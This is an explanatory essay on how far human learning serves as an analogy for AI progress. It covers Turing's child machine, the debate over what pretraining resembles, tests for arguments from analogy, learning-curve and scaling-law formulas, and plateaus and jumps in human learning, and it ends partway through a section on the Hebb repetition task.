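# Human learning as an analogy for progress in AI

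## What is compared when AI progress is likened to human learning

People learn by practice, in many small steps, most of which build on earlier ones. Researchers, executives and journalists often describe progress in artificial intelligence (AI) in the same terms and use the comparison to predict where it will lead. Developers describe successive models as advancing from the level of a school pupil to that of a doctoral student. In *Why I don't think AGI is right around the corner*, the podcast host Dwarkesh Patel (2025) imagines a pupil who cannot learn the saxophone from notes on other pupils' mistakes, and he thinks users have no better way to teach today's models. Sceptics compare AI progress to climbing a tree and believing that the moon is getting close.

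These comparisons usually concern artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly the ability to do, or learn to do, the broad range of mental tasks that people can. Some writers use human learning to argue that AGI is close and others to argue that it is far off, so the analogy alone cannot settle when AGI will arrive. The conclusion depends largely on which process in a machine is compared with which process in a person.

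### How a person improves, and how a neural network does

A child learns the saxophone through repeated practice, listening to how far off each attempt was and adjusting. Patel adds that the editors he employed became very good because they noticed many small things for themselves, thought hard about what the audience responds to, and changed their daily routine accordingly.

With enough practice, a learner also comes to handle several parts of a skill as one unit, which psychologists call chunking. *Learning Curves in Natural and Artificial Systems* (Novikov, 2026) describes a classic case, the telegraph operators whom Bryan and Harter studied in 1899. The operators moved from single letters to words and then to phrases. Their measured performance stopped improving for a time while this regrouping continued.

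A neural network is a long calculation that contains adjustable numbers, called weights. A language model is a neural network that takes in text and gives a probability for every possible next token (a word or piece of a word). A training run is the whole process of setting one model's weights. During the run, a program compares the model's probabilities with the token that came next and expresses the error as a single number, called the loss. It then adjusts each weight slightly to reduce the loss.

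A toy model with one weight, *w*, can show a single training step. Suppose only two words can follow "the cat sat on the", namely "mat" and "roof", and the formula 1/(1 + e^(−*w*)) turns *w* into the probability of "mat". At *w* = 0 that probability is 0.5. The training text continues with "mat". The usual loss for a language model is minus the natural logarithm of the probability it gave to the right word, so here the loss is −ln 0.5, or 0.693. Calculus gives the slope of the loss as 0.5 − 1 = −0.5, so raising *w* will lower the loss. The program multiplies the slope by a small step size, say 0.1, and subtracts the result from *w*, which makes the new weight 0 − 0.1 × (−0.5) = 0.05. The probability of "mat" rises to 0.512 and the loss falls to 0.668.

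A large model has billions of weights, and its developers adjust them over trillions of tokens. Most of this adjustment happens in pretraining, the first and largest stage, in which the model learns to predict text. Developers then usually add reinforcement learning, in which the model tries actions and a program adjusts it according to a reward, such as one point for each correct answer to a mathematics problem.

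So far the comparison works reasonably well, since the saxophonist and the network both go from attempt to error to small correction. But the corrections are rather different. A beginner who plays a wrong note has to work out whether the fault lay in her lips, breath or fingers, while the training program calculates how a slight change to each weight would alter the loss on that example. In pretraining, the model also never tries anything out, because the right answer is already in the text.

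### Four processes that share one word

"Learning", in talk about AI, covers at least four processes, and only one of them is the training run.

A model's weights hold a blurred record of its training data. Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI who later led AI work at Tesla, compared them to a hazy recollection of something read a year ago in his interview with Patel, *Andrej Karpathy — AGI is still a decade away*. He compared the text a user gives the model during a session to working memory. Patel illustrated the difference with figures for Meta's Llama 3, which trained on about 15 trillion tokens. The version with 70 billion weights has about 0.07 bits of weight storage per token of training text, but during a session it stores about 320 kilobytes for each token it reads, some 35 million times as much. These figures measure storage rather than understanding, but they fit Karpathy's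 observation that a model answers questions about a book much better when it is given the chapter to read.

In-context learning is improvement within one session, based on material the model receives there, with no change to its weights. Patel saw this when he wrote essays with a model. Its suggestions for the first few paragraphs were bad, but after he rewrote a paragraph himself and showed it the result, its next suggestions were good. This improvement was lost when the session ended. Some tools save notes in text files for the model to read next time. Karpathy (2025), in *Animals vs Ghosts*, counts this as adaptation through text instead of through weights. Continual learning is more demanding because the system must keep learning after training, retain what it learned before and build on it.

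Progress across successive models differs from one learner's improvement through practice. Developers produce each new model through another training run, often with a different design, different data and more computing power, and how much they carry over from the predecessor varies. Novikov reserves the term "iterative learning" for a system that repeats the same actions under constant conditions and with an unchanging goal. This restriction is sensible because if the conditions change along with the learner, nobody can tell which of the two produced the better result. A line through the scores of successive models joins different systems with different histories, so it does not meet his definition, even if it rises smoothly.

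Researchers learn as well as models. Karpathy told Patel about his project in OpenAI's early years to build an agent (a program that acts towards a goal) that would operate web pages with a keyboard and mouse. The project came far too early, and rewards were so rare that the network had almost nothing to learn from. People have since learned to build the language model first, because it already contains useful representations of text and tasks, and developers now build such agents on top of one.

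| Process | What changes | Nearest human counterpart |
|---|---|---|
| One training run | The weights of one model | In dispute: a childhood, evolution or neither |
| Adaptation within a session or after release | The text in front of the model, including saved notes; the weights only if someone trains it further | Working memory, or reading one's own notes |
| The succession of models | Design, data, computing power and weights, often all together | A new pupil, or a new generation |
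| The field's growing knowledge | What researchers know how to do | A science or a craft |

Arguments go wrong when they start in one row and finish in another. Suppose a manager reasons that AI assistants improve every few months, and that an apprentice who keeps improving ends up running the workshop, so an assistant put to work on the firm's accounts in January will know them thoroughly by December. The first premise is true of successive models, the apprentice is a single learner who keeps what he learns each week, and the conclusion is about adaptation after release. The conclusion could still be true, but the argument doesn't support it. By December the assistant may well be better at accounting in general, because its provider has replaced the underlying model, but it will know more about this firm's suppliers and odd invoices only to the extent that someone has saved notes or paid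 for further training.

The same confusion can also lead to undue pessimism. The fact that a model forgets a session implies nothing about how good its successor will be.

### Turing's child machine

Alan Turing gave the first full statement of the comparison in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950). He had tried out parts of it earlier. The timeline in KubeDojo's *Chapter 10*, an online chapter about that paper, lists a 1947 lecture on intelligence as learning from experience and a 1948 report on education by rewards and punishments.

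Turing guessed that a machine would need no more than about a billion binary digits of storage to pass for a person in written conversation. He wrote about a thousand digits of program a day, so he estimated that sixty people might finish the job in fifty years if they threw nothing away. To find a faster method, he considered how an adult mind develops. He reasoned that it comes from an initial state, an education and other experience, and he proposed programming the mind of a child and then educating it. He pictured the child's brain as a new notebook with "rather little mechanism, and lots of blank sheets", and he assumed, as a first approximation, that teaching the machine would take about as much work as teaching a human child.

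Turing did not expect the first child machine to be any good. The experimenter would teach one, see how well it learned, and then try another. He compared this series to evolution: the structure of the machine corresponds to hereditary material, changes in it to mutations, and the experimenter's judgement to natural selection. He hoped the process would be faster than evolution, because an experimenter who can trace the cause of a weakness does not have to wait for a lucky mutation to fix it. His proposal therefore contains two separate comparisons, one between a machine's education and a childhood, and the other between the series of machines and evolution. Today, the education roughly corresponds to a training run and the series to a succession of models, with researchers using the field's knowledge to select among them.

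Turing also saw a limit to teaching by reward. If a teacher can communicate only through rewards and punishments, the amount of information that reaches the pupil cannot exceed the number of them given. A child who could discover the text of a poem only by guessing, with a blow for every wrong guess, would take many blows to learn it. Turing wanted the teacher to have another channel as well, such as a language for giving orders. Pretraining gets around the same limit in a way he did not describe, by correcting the model on every token of text.

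Turing's "Computing Machinery and Intelligence" offers a plan for building machines that learn as children do, but little evidence that they can. Turing acknowledged this, writing that he had no very convincing positive arguments. He had taught one simple child machine a few things, but he thought his methods too unorthodox for the experiment to count as a real success.

### Whether pretraining resembles a childhood, evolution or neither

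In autumn 2025 two prominent researchers disagreed publicly about what pretraining corresponds to in nature. Richard Sutton, who won the 2024 Turing Award and invented several of the main techniques of reinforcement learning, told Patel in *Richard Sutton* that it corresponds to nothing. Infants wave their hands, move their eyes and make sounds to see what follows, and nobody supplies them with the correct movements. A language model, by contrast, learns from records of what a person did in some situation, and in Sutton's view ordinary life never provides data of that kind.

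Sutton therefore rejects even the view, held by many researchers, that pretraining gives a model reasonable first guesses that later experience can correct. In his view, a guess must be about something that can make it right or wrong, and he sees no goal in text prediction and no consequence in the world that could show an output to be mistaken. In the toy example above, "mat" was the right answer only because somebody had written it.

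Patel objected that children copy the sounds their mothers make, and that school looks much like training data. He also cited the anthropologist Joseph Henrich, who holds that nobody could reason out from scratch how to hunt a seal in the Arctic and prepare the meat safely, so the young have to imitate their elders. Sutton accepted Henrich's account but called imitation a small thing on top of trial and error, and schooling an exception. He said that if we understood a squirrel, we would be almost all the way to understanding human intelligence. One participant in a LessWrong discussion, *On Dwarkesh Patel’s Podcast With Richard Sutton*, complained that the two had talked past each other, because Sutton's model of intelligence was the human infant while Patel had science, mathematics and engineering in mind. That seems right, since a theory of how infants learn to control their limbs could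 be correct without explaining how anyone learns to make semiconductors.

Karpathy answered Sutton a few days later and agreed with him on one narrow point. Animals watch demonstrations, but nobody operates their muscles by remote control while they learn. Training a network on correct answers is closer to that kind of control. (Sutton's remark that psychologists recognise nothing like imitation is a stronger claim, and stronger than his argument needs.) But animals do not start from scratch either. A newborn zebra runs after its mother within a few dozen minutes, which it could not do if it had to begin with random twitches, as a reinforcement learner does. Karpathy concludes that evolution has already supplied most of what an animal needs, that much of what people call learning in young animals is the maturing of a brain, and that the rest is fine adjustment of something powerful that was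 there at birth. AI developers cannot rerun evolution, so they pretrain on the internet instead, and he calls the result "our crappy evolution".

The title of Karpathy's post comes from his argument that present-day research summons "ghosts", statistical distillations of documents that people wrote, rather than building animals. He allowed that further training might make the ghosts more animal-like over time, or that they might remain as different from animals as planes are from birds and still be extremely useful. He put his uncertainty about parts of this in double-digit percentages. In Sequoia Capital's *Andrej Karpathy* (2026), the record of a talk at the investment firm's AI Ascent event, he again recommends thinking of language models as ghosts rather than animals.

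Patel made the best objection to "crappy evolution". He put human DNA at about three gigabytes (three billion letters at two bits each come to less than one), which is too little to specify every connection in a brain. Evolution must therefore pass on something closer to a method for acquiring knowledge than to the knowledge itself, whereas pretraining fills the weights with facts. Karpathy conceded that Patel was right to push back. He replied that pretraining does two separate things, storing knowledge and building general machinery, including the machinery for in-context learning. He would like to keep the machinery and remove much of the knowledge, which he suspects gets in the way.

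Neither "evolution" nor "childhood" describes pretraining well. Pretraining resembles evolution in that it comes first and later learning builds on it, but its content is more like a bookish education, and its method matches neither. Still, a writer's choice of label makes a large difference to the argument that follows. A model that needs trillions of words looks like an absurdly slow child if pretraining is its childhood. If pretraining is treated as evolution, those words correspond to the whole ancestry of the species, and the fair comparison for a child's learning is whatever the model learns afterwards.

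### How to test an argument from analogy

In *Analogy*, the psychologist Dedre Gentner (2025) defines analogy as a likeness in which the same system of relations holds across different elements, whether or not the elements resemble each other. By this definition, AI progress can be analogous to human learning even though weights are not brain cells, as long as the parts of each relate to one another in the same way.

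An argument from analogy compares a familiar case, the source, with a case in question, the target. Because the two are known to be alike in some ways, the arguer infers that the target also has a further feature of the source. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Analogy and Analogical Reasoning* (2013), Keynes introduced the standard terms in 1921. He called the known similarities the positive analogy and the known differences the negative analogy. The neutral analogy consists of features of the source for which nobody yet knows whether the target has a counterpart. In 1966 the philosopher Mary Hesse set the two cases side by side in columns, so that readers can look across for similarities and down for connections within each case.

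When a trainee is the source and an AI model is the target, the positive analogy includes the fall in errors with practice or training. The negative analogy includes the trainee's memory of last week, which a model with fixed weights and no saved notes lacks. Ilya Sutskever, another co-founder of OpenAI, proposed another difference when he told Patel in November 2025 that models generalise dramatically worse than people, meaning that they carry less over to cases unlike those they trained on. The neutral analogy includes the open question of whether steady gains on tasks with checkable answers will bring equal gains on tasks without them. The conclusion of an argument from analogy always comes from this neutral part, because the argument would be unnecessary if we already knew whether the likeness held.

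Counting likenesses and subtracting differences is not a sound way to judge an analogy, because a real likeness may have no bearing on the conclusion. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy borrows a counterexample from Peter Achinstein. "Has the same colour as", among swans, obeys the same logical rules as "is congruent with", among line segments. Swans of the same colour often gather in groups, but it would be wrong to infer that congruent line segments do too.

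Hesse therefore also required that the features within the source be causally connected, and that no property essential to that connection be among the known differences. The comparison of heat with a flowing fluid failed this test once physicists found that heat, unlike the fluid, is not a conserved quantity. Her critics answer that which properties are essential depends on what one wants to conclude. They also cite Benjamin Franklin, who listed a dozen properties that lightning shared with the electricity in his laboratory. He inferred that lightning, too, would be drawn to metal points, and called for an experiment to test this. The critics consider his inference a good one, even though no known cause connected the properties.

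Paul Bartha's 2010 version handles both complaints. He first asks the arguer to state the link, in the source, between the known similarity and the feature to be inferred. This link may be a cause, a strong correlation or a mathematical proof. He then asks whether the same link could hold in the target, or whether some known difference breaks it. Thomas Reid argued in 1785 that the other planets might be inhabited because, like Earth, they orbit the sun and turn on an axis, and several have moons. He never explained how moons are connected to life, so his argument has trouble meeting Bartha's first requirement.

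The manager's comparison with an apprentice is a little stronger. Practice clearly improves an apprentice's command of the firm's accounts, because he finds his own mistakes in these books and remembers the corrections. This depends on memory from one week to the next, which a model with fixed weights and no saved notes lacks. The prediction that next year's model will make fewer errors on textbook accounting problems does not depend on memory between sessions. It rests on data, computing power and better methods. The same difference between AI and human learning can undermine one inference without affecting another, so a general verdict on whether AI "learns like a person" is of little use.

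The support an analogy needs also depends on how strong its conclusion is. Some analogies, such as Turing's child machine, are meant only to show that an idea deserves investigation. A forecast with a date attached needs much more support.

For an argument from human learning to AI progress, the first thing to establish is which of the four processes it concerns, in the premises and again in the conclusion. The remaining checks ask whether the link that holds in people also holds there:

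1. If the argument relies on the shape of a learning curve (a plot of performance or error against the amount of practice, data or computation), can that shape reveal anything about the learner?
2. If it relies on a sudden leap, or on the absence of leaps, would the result survive a different way of scoring?
3. People need some lessons before others. Does the order of training matter to the machine in the same way?
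4. How much experience has each side had, in the same units, and does evolution count towards the human total?
5. Does the system keep and build on what it picks up after training?
6. What does a new model take over from the one before it?
7. When a model passes an examination written for people, does the pass indicate the abilities that it indicates in a person?
8. Does the rate of progress so far give any measure of the distance left?

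## What the shape of a learning curve reveals

Practice speeds people up a lot at first and then less and less. Labour hours in an aircraft factory fall in the same way as output accumulates, and so does a neural network's loss as its developers add data. Bartha's test requires a link between the shape of a curve and the way the learner works before we can infer from similar curves that the learners are similar, and that a machine's progress will therefore continue as a person's does. To look for that link, a reader can check what the curve measures, what its horizontal axis counts and whose results it averages, and then consider whether a quite different learner could have produced the same curve.

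### Four curves and their formulas

In 1926 Snoddy proposed what psychologists now call the power law of practice, and in 1959 Crossman used it in a study of cigar rolling. Allen Newell and Paul Rosenbloom gave it its standing in 1981, when they examined 15 experiments on tasks from simple movements to problem solving. The formula is

*T*(*n*) = *m* + *g* × *n*^(−*r*)

where *T*(*n*) is the average time a person takes on trial *n*, *m* is the time that long practice approaches, *g* is the gap between that time and the time on the first trial, and *r* sets the speed of learning. With *r* = 0.5, half the gap is left at trial 4 and a quarter at trial 16.

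The main rival is an exponential curve:

*T*(*n*) = *m* + *g* × e^(−*rn*)

The symbols mean the same, except that *g* is now the gap before the first trial. *Refining the Law of Practice* (Evans, Brown and colleagues, 2018) explains that under the exponential, every trial removes the same fraction of the remaining gap. Under the power law, that fraction is about *r*/*n*, so it keeps shrinking, as if the ability to learn were running out. Newell and Rosenbloom found that the power law fitted better in all 15 experiments, and psychologists built theories of the mind on this result. One such theory holds that every repetition leaves a separate memory and that the first memory retrieved supplies the answer, which would produce a power law.

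The engineer T. Wright found a similar regularity in aircraft production in 1936. Each time a factory's total output doubled, the labour needed per aircraft fell by the same fraction:

*H*(*n*) = *H*₁ × *n*^(−*w*)

Here *H*(*n*) is the labour for aircraft number *n*, *H*₁ is the labour for the first, and *w* determines how much labour each doubling of cumulative output saves. If that saving is 20%, *w* is about 0.32, and a factory that spends 1,000 hours on its first aircraft spends 800 on the second, 640 on the fourth and 512 on the eighth.

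For neural networks the corresponding formula is a scaling law, which researchers fit to the results of many training runs. A common version is

*L*(*M*, *D*) = *E* + *A*/*M*^(*α*) + *B*/*D*^(*β*)

where *L* is the loss on text the model did not train on, *M* is the number of weights and *D* is the number of training tokens. *E* is the loss that would remain however large *M* and *D* became. The other four symbols are constants that researchers estimate from the runs: *A* and *B* set how much loss comes from too small a model and too little data, and *α* and *β* set how fast those two parts fall. Novikov puts both exponents at about 0.34, so doubling the data removes about 21% of the data part. He remarks that an engineer planning a language model is using Wright's curve with tokens in place of aircraft. Nobody concludes from this that a language model works like an aircraft factory, and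 it is hard to see why the same likeness should count for more when the other curve comes from a person.

### What averaging does to the human curve

Newell and Rosenbloom had averaged each experiment over its participants before fitting a curve. In 2000 Andrew Heathcote, Scott Brown and Douglas Mewhort fitted a power law and an exponential to each person separately, using 40 data sets from 475 people. The exponential fitted most individuals better. They also found that averaging the curves of exponential learners biases the result towards a power law.

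An example with two learners shows why. Suppose Ann and Ben both start 8 seconds slower than their best times. Ann halves her gap every 10 trials and Ben halves his every 40, so both curves are exponential. Their average gap shrinks by 33% over the first 10 trials, by 20% between trials 40 and 50, and by only 16% between trials 80 and 90. Learning seems to be slowing down, although each learner's gap keeps shrinking by the same percentage per trial. This happens because both learners contribute to the early improvement, but later only Ben has much left to gain. With many learners whose speeds vary widely, the average curve can come very close to a power law.

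Evans and colleagues later checked whether the exponential had won only because it is the more flexible formula. They went back to 17 experiments from the earlier survey, added one more data set, and judged each formula by how well it would predict responses left out of the fit. In most of the tasks the best formula was an exponential with a slow start:

*T*(*n*) = *m* + *g* × (*τ* + 1)/(*τ* + e^(*rn*))

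The symbol *τ* measures the delay, and *τ* = 0 gives the ordinary exponential. A slow start can occur when someone works out each answer at first and later remembers it. In one task, people checked statements such as "F + 9 = O" by counting letters through the alphabet, and on some items they became much faster quite suddenly. The team was not independent, since three of its four members, Heathcote, Brown and Mewhort, had produced the earlier result, but the new method addressed a real objection to that result.

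The typical person in these experiments does not follow a power law, which undermines any argument that starts from the claim that people and neural networks both do. This doesn't show that people and networks learn differently, because that conclusion would also require evidence that the shape of a learning curve reflects how the learner learns.

### One learner in three environments

*Non-random Deviations from the Power Law of Practice* (2009) suggests that, to explain skill, researchers should study the environment in which people use it as well as people's internal mechanisms. Novikov goes much further, arguing that the shape of a learning curve depends mainly on how often the learner meets each situation, and only secondarily on the learner.

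He starts his derivation by defining the learning level as the probability that the next situation is one the learner has already mastered and not forgotten. In the simplest version, the learner forgets nothing and masters a situation the first time it occurs.

Let *p_k* be the probability that a trial presents situation *k*. The chance that this situation has not occurred in *D* trials is (1 − *p_k*)^*D*. The learner fails on the next trial only if it presents some situation that never came up before. Adding up that chance over all situations gives the unlearned share:

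*x*(*D*) = Σ *p_k* × (1 − *p_k*)^*D*

If there are 100 equally common situations, every *p_k* is 0.01 and the sum reduces to 0.99^*D*. The unlearned share is about 37% after 100 trials and 2% after 400. Each 100 trials removes about 63% of what is left, so the curve is exponential.

In most real activities, some situations are much more common than others. A few words make up a large part of any book, for example, and many others occur in it only once. Suppose that *p_k* is proportional to *k*^−(1+*b*), where *k* now ranks the situations from most common to rarest and *b* is a positive number. After *D* trials, the learner has probably met the situations with a probability above 1/*D* and missed most of the rarer ones. The border lies at a rank proportional to *D*^(1/(1+*b*)). The total probability of the situations beyond rank *k* is proportional to *k*^(−*b*). Substituting the border rank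 for *k* shows that the unlearned share is proportional to *D*^(−*b*/(1+*b*)), a power law.

With *b* = 1 the exponent is 1/2, so halving the error takes four times as many trials. With *b* = 0.5 it is 1/3, and halving the error takes eight times as many. The formulas give these unlearned shares:

| Trials | 100 equally common situations | Power-law frequencies, *b* = 1 | Power-law frequencies, *b* = 0.5 |
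|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 37% | 6.9% | 20% |
| 400 | 1.8% | 3.5% | 13% |
| 800 | 0.03% | 2.4% | 10% |

All three columns describe the same learner. Someone who saw only the curves might well think the first column came from a learner who keeps up the pace and the others from learners who tire.

Marcus Hutter of DeepMind had published the same calculation five years earlier in *Learning Curve Theory* (Hutter, 2021). He analysed a program that stores every labelled example and repeats the stored label when the same item returns. The program fails only on new items, so its error follows the sum above, and he obtained the same exponent. When he applied the model to the first 20,469 words of a book, a power law fitted the error reasonably well, but with larger samples the error fell faster than the fitted line because a finite text contains only so many different words. Even frequencies that fall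 exponentially with rank produced a power law, with an exponent of 1. Hutter called the model "totally unrealistic" as a picture of deep learning, but he believed it captured a true reason for the scaling laws.

Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023) derived the formula for neural networks in *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*. They supposed that a network learns separate pieces of knowledge or skill, which they call quanta, starting with those it needs most often. To test this, they built an artificial task with 500 subtasks whose frequencies followed a power law with *b* = 0.4. In each subtask, the network had to say whether three particular positions in a string of 100 binary digits held an odd or even number of ones. Larger networks, and networks trained on more data, learned more subtasks, roughly in order of frequency. The loss on a single subtask stayed level for a while and then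 dropped, but the average loss followed a power law, so a smooth average can hide sudden learning.

The results from real language models were less tidy. Michaud and colleagues examined seven models with between 19 million and 6.4 billion weights, excluding those that encode the vocabulary. The average loss of the six smallest followed a power law with an exponent of 0.083, but the largest did not fit the line. On most tokens, the loss fell at several model sizes rather than at just one. The team explains this by proposing that most tokens depend on several quanta. This may be right, but it makes the hypothesis hard to refute, because a sharp drop can be attributed to one quantum and a gradual decline to several. The earlier work assumed the power-law frequencies, whereas *Neural Scaling Laws Rooted in the Data Distribution* (2024) derives them from a model of how data cluster. It also suggests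 that networks learn quanta gradually and in parallel.

Novikov regards the matching exponents as evidence that the regularity is general. He writes that researchers on human work and on neural networks derived the formula so far apart in time that neither group can have borrowed it from the other. But the paper he cites for the derivation from human work is dated 2026, later than Hutter's. Even independent derivations should reach the same exponent if they start from the same assumption about frequencies, so their agreement confirms the algebra but isn't evidence that learners work this way.

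### Three mechanisms behind the same curve

Uneven frequencies are only one way to get a power law, and Novikov describes two others. The first is the averaging that Heathcote, Brown and Mewhort detected. If learning speeds vary across people according to a gamma distribution (a standard description of positive quantities in which a few values are much larger than the rest), the average of their exponential curves is exactly a power law:

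*x*(*t*) = (1 + *st*)^(−*c*)

Here *x*(*t*) is the average share of the error left after *t* trials, and *s* and *c* describe the spread of speeds.

The other mechanism can operate within a single training run. Near a solution, a network's error can be approximated as a sum of independent components. Each training step shrinks each component by its own constant fraction, which is large for some and tiny for others. The fast components soon become negligible and the slow ones remain, much as Ben's gap outlasted Ann's. If the fractions follow a suitable power law, so does the total error, and the exponent is again *b*/(1+*b*).

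A group of different learners, a single learner in an uneven environment, and a single calculation with fast and slow parts can all produce the same learning curve. Novikov concludes that researchers cannot infer the internal mechanism of a natural or artificial intelligence from its learning curve.

One of his variants counts against his other claim, that the curve mainly reflects the environment. In this variant, all situations are equally common, but the chance of mastering a new one falls in proportion to the square of the share still unlearned. The error then declines in proportion to 1/√*D* in the long run, as it does for a perfect memoriser when *b* = 1. A power law is therefore no better a guide to the environment than to the learner.

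Novikov also says that it is practically impossible to use data to tell the mechanisms apart. This is true for someone who has only the final curve. Finding the mechanism usually requires breaking the curve into its components. Heathcote, Brown and Mewhort had the individual results, so they could see what averaging had done. Michaud and colleagues could split the error on their artificial task by subtask.

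### When the learner can generalise

Novikov acknowledges that his model includes neither transfer (the effect of learning one task on performance at another) nor generalisation to new cases. Psychologists regard both as decisive for skill. In the model, a learner who has met a thousand situations is no better prepared than a beginner for an unfamiliar one.

There are a million ways to add two whole numbers from 0 to 999. After 100,000 random problems, a learner who can only repeat answers it has already seen would still fail about 90% of the time. A child who understands carrying will get most of the million right after a few dozen examples. Both learners face the same problems at the same frequencies, but their curves are very different. The claim that the environment mainly determines the curve's shape is therefore wrong for this sort of task. Novikov's warning about hidden mechanisms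 still holds, because it requires only that different learners sometimes produce the same curve.

Cagnetta, Kang and Wyart (2025), in *Learning curves theory for hierarchically compositional data with power-law distributed features*, tested the frequency formula on networks that do generalise. They generated data from artificial grammars. A symbol at the top expands into several lower symbols, each of these expands again, and the last layer is the string the network receives. A network that learns the rules can handle strings it has never seen. The researchers gave some rules power-law frequencies and set the networks two tasks.

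In the first task a network had to name the symbol at the top. Once it had enough data, its error fell with the exponent *b*/(1+*b*), as the memorising models predict. The layers of rules determined how much data it needed before this decline began. In the second task a network had to predict the last token of the string from the ones before it. The exponent still depended on the data, but it was set by their layered structure, and the frequencies affected only the finer details of the curve. The second task is much closer to pretraining, so at least in these artificial grammars, the simple formula fails on the task more relevant to language models.

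If two learners receive the same examples and take the same test, a consistent difference between their learning curves has to come from the learners. In their review *The Shape of Learning Curves*, Viering and Loog (2021) illustrate this with two curves that cross. One learner makes fewer errors when examples are scarce, and the other makes fewer when they are plentiful. Viering and Loog found no universal shape, and some learners get worse with more data.

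Comparisons between people and neural networks rarely keep everything else the same. In 1885 Hermann Ebbinghaus counted how many repetitions he needed to recite lists of meaningless syllables, and later studies of human productivity measured the speed or cost of repeating one task. As Viering and Loog point out, these measurements resemble testing a machine on its own training examples. Machine-learning researchers usually care about performance on new examples.

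The fact that language models' loss follows the same law as human practice does not show that the models will become experts. The human curve shows how long people take over a repeated task, averaged across a group in which most individuals follow a different formula. The machine curve shows errors on new text as the training data grow. Hutter's program, which can only look up stored labels, also produces a power law, and nobody expects it to become an expert. A flattening curve also doesn't prove that a model merely memorises, since people's curves flatten too.

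### Curves over data, steps and computation

Researchers use "learning curve" for plots with different horizontal axes, and Novikov distinguishes three kinds. A curve over data shows how much experience a learner needs. A curve over training steps, with the data fixed, shows how many repetitions of a calculation the learner needs. A scaling law shows how well a model of a given size will perform with a given amount of data and computing power.

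A system's learning curve can have a different shape depending on what the horizontal axis measures, so calling the system an "exponential learner" or a "power-law learner" is meaningless without naming the axis. When the loss is a simple bowl-shaped function of the weights, each training step removes a constant fraction of the remaining avoidable error, so the curve over steps is exponential. The same model's error can follow a power law as the amount of training data grows. Similarly, in some standard reinforcement-learning methods, the error in estimates of future reward shrinks exponentially with the number of rounds of recalculation, but halving it takes about four times as many real attempts at the task.

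The exponents for data and computation also differ. A training run takes roughly six operations per weight per token. With both exponents in the scaling law at 0.34, halving the avoidable loss takes about 7.7 times the data and 7.7 times the weights, so it takes about 59 times the computation. A planner who mistook the data exponent for a computation exponent would use only 7.7 times the computation, which would reduce the avoidable loss by about 29% instead of half.

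The three curves sometimes have the same shape. Hutter notes that data, steps and computation grow in proportion if a model uses every example once and its size and the number of examples per step stay fixed. The curves then differ only in scale. Their shapes diverge once developers reuse data or enlarge the model.

Suppose a hospital trains a model on 10,000 patient records, going through them repeatedly until its error on a separate set of records stops falling. The plateau shows that more passes over the same records no longer help, but it doesn't show whether another 10,000 records would. A manager who compares the model to a junior doctor who stopped improving after a few years could wrongly conclude that the model has reached its limit, because the doctor kept seeing new patients while the model was trained on the same records. To test whether more records would help, the hospital can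 train separate copies of the model on 2,500, 5,000 and 10,000 records and test them all on the same unseen patients. If the error is clearly lower with 10,000 records than with 5,000, more records will probably help.

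## Telling gradual improvement from sudden improvement

The networks that Michaud and colleagues trained on 500 subtasks improved smoothly on average, although they learned each subtask abruptly. The same may be true of people, which affects two common arguments about AI. One is that people learn gradually, so machines will too, and everyone will see general intelligence coming. The other is that a child who couldn't read last month may be reading this month, so an unimpressive system may be close to a large change. Each argument requires a fact about how people learn and evidence that machines learn the same way.

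### Plateaus and jumps in people

The best-known evidence against steady improvement comes from telegraphy. Learners' speed at sending Morse code climbed fairly steadily, but their receiving speed levelled off, sometimes for weeks, before climbing again. In *Studies on the Telegraphic Language* (1899), Bryan and Harter attributed these plateaus to learners chunking letters into words and phrases, a process that a speed test does not detect while it is happening.

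Later psychologists doubted that plateaus were common. According to *Chapter 07* (2011), an online textbook chapter on cognition, Fred Keller of Harvard spoke of the "phantom plateau". Fitts and Posner found gradual improvement in almost all motor skills and said in 1967 that there were no plateaus. Such a conclusion is weaker if it rests on averages over many learners. If every learner stalls for two weeks, but each at a different time, the average shows no plateau.

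Averaging can also hide jumps. In the 1950s the psychologist William Estes warned that a single average curve could come from an infinite variety of individual ones. Smith and Ell (2015), in *One Giant Leap for Categorizers*, illustrated his point with 50 simulated learners. Each guessed until a moment of insight and then answered almost perfectly, but the insight came at a different time for each learner. The average rose slowly over 100 blocks of trials, even though none of the learners improved gradually.

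To recover the jump, Smith and Ell aligned the learners at the block in which each first reached a set standard, rather than at the start of practice, and averaged their accuracy for each block before and after it. They used this "backward learning curve" with people learning to sort striped patterns by a simple rule. Accuracy averaged 56% before learners reached the standard and 97% afterwards, and nearly all of the change came between two successive blocks of six trials. In a second experiment, with rectangles, the averages were 55% and 96%.

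This method can itself create an apparent jump. The block just before a learner reaches the standard cannot be a good one, or the good run would have started there, and the blocks just after cannot be bad. To check for this, Smith and Ell simulated 676 kinds of learner, covering many combinations of true ability before and after. The simulated learners whose scores jumped as much as the real people's had truly improved by about that much, so the method had not created the real people's jump. A smaller jump would be more likely to come from the method.

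In a study of memory for lists, Jensen (1963) plotted single items for single people and found that an item usually went from guessing level to nearly 100% correct on one trial. When he reversed the order of the middle items about halfway through learning, his subjects took no longer and made no more errors than 30 people whose list stayed the same. That is hard to explain if every earlier repetition had strengthened memory of the old order.

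Roediger and Arnold's *The one-trial learning controversy and its aftermath* describes a 1957 experiment by Irvin Rock that started a long dispute about whether people learn gradually or all at once. People learned pairs of items. Whenever someone in the experimental group forgot a pair, Rock replaced it with a new one, so nobody in that group could build up a memory over several failed attempts. They learned their lists as fast as a control group that kept the same pairs throughout. But people tend to forget the harder pairs, so replacing them also made the experimental group's lists easier over time, and Rock's result does not settle much.

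In several standard animal experiments, the group's average learning curve is smooth even though individual animals improve abruptly. These include pigeons learning to peck at a light that comes before food, rabbits learning to blink at a signal, and mice learning their way in a water maze. The typical animal's performance rises sharply from the untrained level to roughly that of a well-trained animal, often in close to a single step.

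### Learning by repetition in the Hebb task

Learning by repetition should be gradual if any learning is. In 1961 the psychologist Donald Hebb showed people sequences of nine digits and asked them to recall each one immediately. Without telling them, he repeatedly mixed one sequence in with new ones. On average, recall of the repeated sequence improved steadily while recall of the new ones stayed level. Most psychologists since have concluded that each repetition strengthens the memory a little, whether or not the person notices the repetition.

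In *Revisiting Hebb*, Musfeld and Oberauer (2026) checked this against two data sets of about 300 people each. In one, people had to remember arrays of six coloured squares, and one array came up 30 times. In the other, they had to recall sequences of nine consonants, and one sequence came up 20 times. The group average rose smoothly in both data sets, as it had for Hebb.

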